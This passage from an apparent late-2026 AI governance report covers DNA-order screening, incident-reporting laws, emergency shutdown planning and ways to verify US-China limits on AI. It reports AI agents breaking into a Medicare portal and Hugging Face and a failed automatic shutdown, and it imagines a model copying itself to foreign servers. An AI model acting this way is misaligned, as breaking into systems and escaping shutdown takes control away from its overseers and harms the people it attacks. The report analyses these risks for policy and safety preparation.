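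Buyers can try to avoid a match by splitting a gene into short pieces and ordering them from several companies. They can also use AI to change a protein's sequence in a way that might keep it working. Wittmann and colleagues tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) by redesigning known toxins and viral proteins on a computer. Screening software missed many of the designs. After an update, it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous. Someone who submitted 100 such designs could still expect about three to pass, though a company that kept refusing the same customer's orders would have good reason to report them to the police.

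Screening of synthetic DNA orders was still largely voluntary in the United States at the start of 2026. The Biden administration's 2024 framework told recipients of federal research money to buy only from companies that screen, but private buyers could still use companies that do not. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. In early 2026 senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have the Commerce Department make screening compulsory. Britain relies on voluntary guidance, while the European Commission has proposed binding rules. Even if one country required screening, buyers there could still order from companies abroad that do not screen.

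If somebody releases a pathogen, early detection matters because infections can grow exponentially. When cases double every three days, an outbreak found two weeks earlier is about 25 times smaller. Ordinary tests detect known diseases and could miss an engineered one. Laboratories can instead sequence all the genetic material in a wastewater sample and look for anything unfamiliar or suddenly more common. A national system would need machines, trained staff and months of normal readings for comparison.

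Vaccines arrive later still. The first covid-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, and the vaccine coalition CEPI hopes to cut this to 100 days for a future pathogen. At the same doubling time, cases would double 33 times in 100 days, in theory enough for a single case to grow to more than the world's population. Real outbreaks slow down long before that, but one could still spread widely before a vaccine is ready, so hospitals and power stations need protective masks in storage beforehand. Masks are useful against almost any airborne disease, so officials can buy them without knowing which one to expect.

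Screening DNA orders mainly hinders amateurs and small groups, because a state can make its own DNA and a skilled biologist may be able to get a pathogen from nature or a laboratory. Detection and stockpiles help against an outbreak from any source, including a misaligned AI system that had persuaded or paid people to do the laboratory work. They don't protect against a system that attacks only through computers.

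### Reporting, planning and stopping

A government can respond to an AI emergency only if somebody tells it that one has begun. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. These deadlines are much shorter than the 83 days that passed before OpenAI told Australia about the break-in at the country's Medicare portal. But California's definition might not have covered that case, because it requires death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Near misses, which are the most useful warnings, can therefore go unreported.

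Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, make a broader case for preparation. They fear that a disaster could set AI back for decades, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did nuclear power, and think practised responses would make panic less likely. To that end they recommend that the government:

- write contingency plans for particular AI scenarios, so that it can change policy quickly;
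- bring AI companies into the updating of CISA's incident response playbooks;
- hold regular exercises with companies and nonprofits;
- set up a way to review incidents and learn from them;
- discuss real-time incident response with other countries, adversaries included.

They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers, which would help when executives would rather hide an incident. Under their plan, officials would prepare rules for mandatory reporting and testing now but use them only if voluntary cooperation proved inadequate. That made sense in 2025 as a way to avoid premature regulation, but the long delays in 2026 suggest that the voluntary approach has already failed, at least for incidents.

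An emergency also requires experts whom the government doesn't employ. Rosen and Covino propose a National AI Reserve Corps of specialists who already have security clearances, and an emergency council that could call on them once an incident passed a defined level of severity. The corps would cost less than employing all of them permanently, but many of the best candidates work for the companies that would be under investigation.

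*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* focuses on coordination, and its main recommendations do not include a new power to halt a system. The government still has no general power to do this, which is why it turned to export-control law in June. Even after a legal order, somebody at the company has to end the runs, cancel the agents' passwords, cut their network connections and search for copies elsewhere, without destroying the records that investigators need. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September, which is a good reason to rehearse these steps. Rosen and Covino suggest assigning a separate identifier to each agent used by federal agencies, so that staff can see which agent did what and withdraw its permissions.

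Stopping a model could itself do harm once hospitals or power companies depend on it. An emergency plan therefore has to specify which services would continue without the model, and how.

Of all these measures, a rehearsed shutdown is the most direct protection against loss of control, but it works only while the system is confined to machines its operators can reach. OpenAI took eight days to notice that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. If a more capable model had spent that time copying itself to rented servers in several countries, an order to one American company would no longer have been enough. A halt order also wouldn't stop people from using open or stolen weights, or officials from misusing a model themselves.

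## Can states agree on limits and verify them?

The US government can order an American company to stop, but Chinese companies and military laboratories can ignore such an order. Limiting developers in both countries would require the two governments to agree, and neither would trust an agreement for long without a way to detect cheating. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for incidents, but they had announced no specific limit on what either may build. Most methods of verifying such a limit were still proposals.

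### Why each side keeps going

A country that slows only its own developers takes on all the disadvantages of slowing down, and much of the danger remains if its rival continues. Both governments may therefore keep racing even if each would prefer that both slow down. A promise alone is weak protection. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which provided for no routine inspections, and then secretly ran a large biological weapons programme.

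How good verification has to be depends on what a cheat stands to gain. Suppose a government gains *G* by cheating unnoticed and loses *L* if somebody notices, and the probability that somebody notices is *p*. Cheating pays if

(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*.

If a state would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, any chance of detection above 50% is enough to deter it. If the gain is ten times the loss, the chance has to exceed about 91%. A government that expects advanced AI to decide which country dominates the world would put the gain very high.

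Export controls make an agreement harder in some ways. China complains that they constrain its companies, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’*. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November chip rule, CNA reports. An analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit thinks a pending American bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment would probably cross a red line for Beijing. Controls also push Chinese developers towards smuggled and domestic chips, which are the hardest for outsiders to count.

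But a shortage of chips also gives China a reason to negotiate. It would gain from a limit that restrains its better-equipped rival, and Washington could offer looser controls in return. The American lead makes Washington less willing to negotiate. After the September summit, Trump said the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Public comparisons put the gap closer to half a year, so he may overestimate what an agreement would put at risk.

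### Locating the chips

Nearly every verification plan starts with hardware. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips to uranium, which governments track to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

A chip can help prove where it is. It holds a secret key, and a server at a known place sends it a random number to sign with that key. The server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a reply after *t* milliseconds means the chip is at most 150*t* km away. If a server in Singapore gets its answer in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 km and can't be on the Chinese mainland. The operator can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look nearer.

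Some of this technology exists. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from such delays, starting with its Blackwell chips. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location checks a condition of exporting advanced chips, starting six months after it became law. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere else. Like the testing bills, the bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January.

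A smuggler could defeat the location check by keeping the chips offline. BIS would then know that something was wrong, but not where the chips were. A skilled attacker might extract a chip's key and use it in a device near the server. Older chips and Chinese ones would lack the feature. The check also doesn't identify the user, so a company in Beijing may be using a chip that is in Malaysia.

The Act as it stands would also be a poor basis for a treaty, because it covers only exports and the reports would go only to the American government. China could not use them to check on chips in the United States. Beijing already distrusts chip tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Both countries would accept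 a check only if it applied to both countries' chips and engineers on each side could examine its design.

### Declaring the data centres

Governments could also tell each other about their largest data centres, including how many chips each one holds and who operates it. No treaty requires this. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required American companies to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips, but only to their own government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

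Other countries can check a declaration of that size from outside. With cooling and other equipment, 100,000 H100s draw about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellite images can show the buildings, cooling plant and power lines, and chipmakers' sales records should match the declared totals.

Small clusters are much easier to hide. Running for a year, a cluster of 760 H100s could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It would need only about one megawatt, which a warehouse or factory might also use. Small clusters also become more useful as methods improve. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 1,200 in four years. More and more of the training runs that a treaty was meant to limit would therefore fall below a fixed threshold.

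### Checking what the chips computed

From the outside, a declared data centre looks the same whether it is serving customers or training a forbidden model. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to tell the difference. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it was working on, and the developer would keep records of its training data, code and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector could then pick a snapshot, repeat a short stretch of the recorded training and check whether the resulting weights matched the snapshot.

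Inspectors could check a random sample of the declared chips instead of every one. If a secret training run used 1% of the declared chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one chip used in the run. This calculation does not cover undeclared chips.

Parts of such a system are already on sale. Some AI chips can prove to a customer which software they have loaded, a feature meant to protect private data. The other parts are still being researched, and rival governments have never used such a system to check on each other. A developer might replace the software that takes the snapshots. Repeating a calculation on different chips can also give slightly different numbers, which a cheating developer could use to explain away a mismatch. The records would contain the developer's most valuable secrets, so the two sides would need a secure place to check them.

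Newer training methods that use reinforcement learning are harder to verify, because chips spend much of their time running the model on practice tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers. Even a perfect check would measure only how much training took place, so testers would still have to find out what the resulting model could do.

### Sending inspectors

Inspection has a long record in other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts nuclear material, seals equipment and leaves cameras in place between visits. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. Those inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Even a working inspection system can fail when relations between states deteriorate.

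No international body has similar powers over AI data centres. The European Commission can demand access to models, but only from companies that serve the European market. American export officers visit some foreign buyers, but a buyer can fool them with dummy servers like the ones in a Southeast Asian warehouse. Labels prove little, so an inspector would need to connect equipment to the chips and check that they respond.

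If inspectors visit every six months and a forbidden training run takes three, the run has a 50% chance of starting and finishing between visits. Permanent monitoring equipment would cover the time between visits at declared sites. For undeclared sites, inspectors would need the right to visit at short notice wherever they suspected cheating. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had such a right since 1997, but none is known to have used it. Governments would be at least as reluctant about such inspections in AI, because learning how a data centre works would also teach inspectors how to steal from it or disable it.

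Today's methods could therefore support an agreement about very large data centres, with a fair chance of exposing a large violation. These methods could not verify a ban on small training runs or show that someone had deleted every copy of a model's weights.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a strategy that can work without a treaty. They argue that if one state tries to dominate through AI and succeeds, its rivals are at its mercy, and if it loses control of the system, everyone may suffer. The rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project, first by covertly degrading its training and, in the extreme case, by striking its data centres. A state that expects sabotage would not make the attempt.

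The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claims it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, states would have to tell one another how they would respond to particular steps, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside those centres.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), questions whether those conditions can last. Each state has to be able to see its rivals' projects and damage them, so developers' security must be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign spies. This conflicts with protecting model weights from the most capable states, because security that keeps those states out would also prevent them from covertly sabotaging a project.

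A government might also attack a harmless project by mistake. Suppose one large project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and that intelligence agencies recognise 90% of these but also wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. About two alarms in three would then be false. A government would also have trouble saying when a rival had gone too far, because AI research speeds up gradually, whereas a nuclear missile launch is a distinct event. Sabotage might achieve little, because developers save copies of a model during training and can resume from the last one. Bombing the data centre would cause a longer delay, but might start a war between nuclear powers.

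The paper's proposals on terrorism are easier to accept. Hendrycks and colleagues want all states to track AI chips and protect model weights so that terrorists can't get either. The United States and China share that interest and could cooperate on it while still competing.

### An agreed halt

MIRI's agenda favours stopping frontier development altogether, in two steps. Governments would first build an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor dangerous AI work and stop it on demand. They could later use it for a Halt, a worldwide moratorium lasting until researchers had good reason to believe that progress could resume safely. The agenda says this might take decades.

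Separating the two steps makes the proposal more persuasive, because someone who thinks a moratorium is unnecessary today may still want governments to be able to impose one in an emergency. The agenda compares the halt with three other futures and rates the danger in each.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
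| US government project to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements by people who think building superintelligence soon would probably cause human extinction. The raters also assume that the halt works, which would require the main powers to agree on the danger, account for nearly all advanced chips and be willing to enforce the ban on a country that broke it. MIRI concedes that a halt would be hard to implement, would delay AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy.

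The low rating for misuse looks optimistic, because a halt wouldn't recall open-weight models people have already downloaded. Enforcement would also become harder over time. If efficiency kept tripling every year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take fewer than two after ten years. A halt on large training runs would slow the experiments behind those gains, but a moratorium lasting decades would probably have to restrict research as well. Governments would then police what scientists write and discuss, and the body in charge would have powers that a future government could abuse.

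### A negotiated slowdown

A negotiated slowdown, the approach of the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, would let development continue at a lower speed. By the inequality above, weaker verification may be enough to deter violations, because a government gains less by secretly exceeding a modest limit than by secretly breaking a total ban. But small violations are also harder to detect, since inspectors have to measure whether a permitted training run was too big, whereas under a halt any huge run is a breach.

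The governments would also have to agree on a kind of limit, and each kind favours one side. By one estimate, American companies have 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. If both countries let their compute grow by the same percentage each year, that ratio would stay the same, which China has little reason to accept. If both instead cap their compute at today's American level, the United States would give up its lead, because China's compute is forecast to grow 1.9-fold a year and would reach the cap in a little over four years. A workable deal would probably fall between these two, perhaps with looser export controls as a concession to China.

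The United States would also need a domestic law to hold its own companies to the agreed pace. Like the delay from export controls, a slowdown would help only if people used the time to prepare.

### What Washington and Beijing say they agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in September 2026, around the time of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called the talks the countries' first AI dialogue, although officials had met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024.

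The two governments gave similar accounts of the September summit. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a channel for incidents. China confirmed the channel and the November talks. According to Stan (2026), in *'Always under human control'*, China's readout said a little more about their purpose, noting that Xi told Trump the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reported that, within days, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies.

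An incident channel does not set any limits, but it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an escaped American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, the US government could explain that no American agency had ordered the attack. The government would first have to know about the attack, though, and OpenAI was slow to notice the Hugging Face break-in.

The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November agree less closely. That day Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Chinese readout promised greater cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* noted that Washington had not yet published its own account. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry recorded Xi's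 call to keep AI under human control and Trump's support for cooperation, but described no specific safety mechanism.

Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what the guardrails would cover or when negotiations would take place. The announcement doesn't strictly contradict his rejection of global rules, since he may accept a deal with one country but refuse rules from an international body.

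Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, was more specific in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), describing an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This would extend a November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But this is the American account, while published reports of China's readout contain only Xi's general phrase about human control. Neither government has explained how to verify such a promise, which depends on software and orders inside an army's command system.

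Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that AI safety talks have probably become less likely since the Nvidia scandal, because the Chinese see a divided administration and don't know whom to talk to. The new Congress may press for tighter chip controls in January, which would make talks even harder.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November that year. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* lists its four aims:

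- humans should stay in control of AI systems and be able to intervene;
- developers should disclose risks and report incidents;
- independent experts should assess how well companies manage the risks;
- the public should benefit from AI, for instance in science and medicine.

Burnham based his appeal partly on a letter from UK AISI. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. It also said it was highly uncertain whether AI would outpace human oversight.

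The compact would be closer to a shared standard for companies than to an arms-control treaty, because none of its aims would limit how much compute a country may use or how fast its models may improve. It would also come late. At the pace measured early this year, the length of task that models can complete will grow about six- to sevenfold before the Manchester summit. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait until then, and UK AISI plans to publish draft international technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December 2026.

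The Miami summit had not taken place by 4 December. Burnham intends to outline his ideas there, and Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year. In September, a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report, says Burnham must reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies on a tight schedule.

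The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the British government has also spoken of a regulatory "coalition of the willing". Such a group could make incident reports and independent tests a condition of selling models in its markets, but it could not restrain training in the United States or China. Its members might have more influence over hardware. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, but The National also reports opposition in the Netherlands to a new measure restricting China's access to chips.
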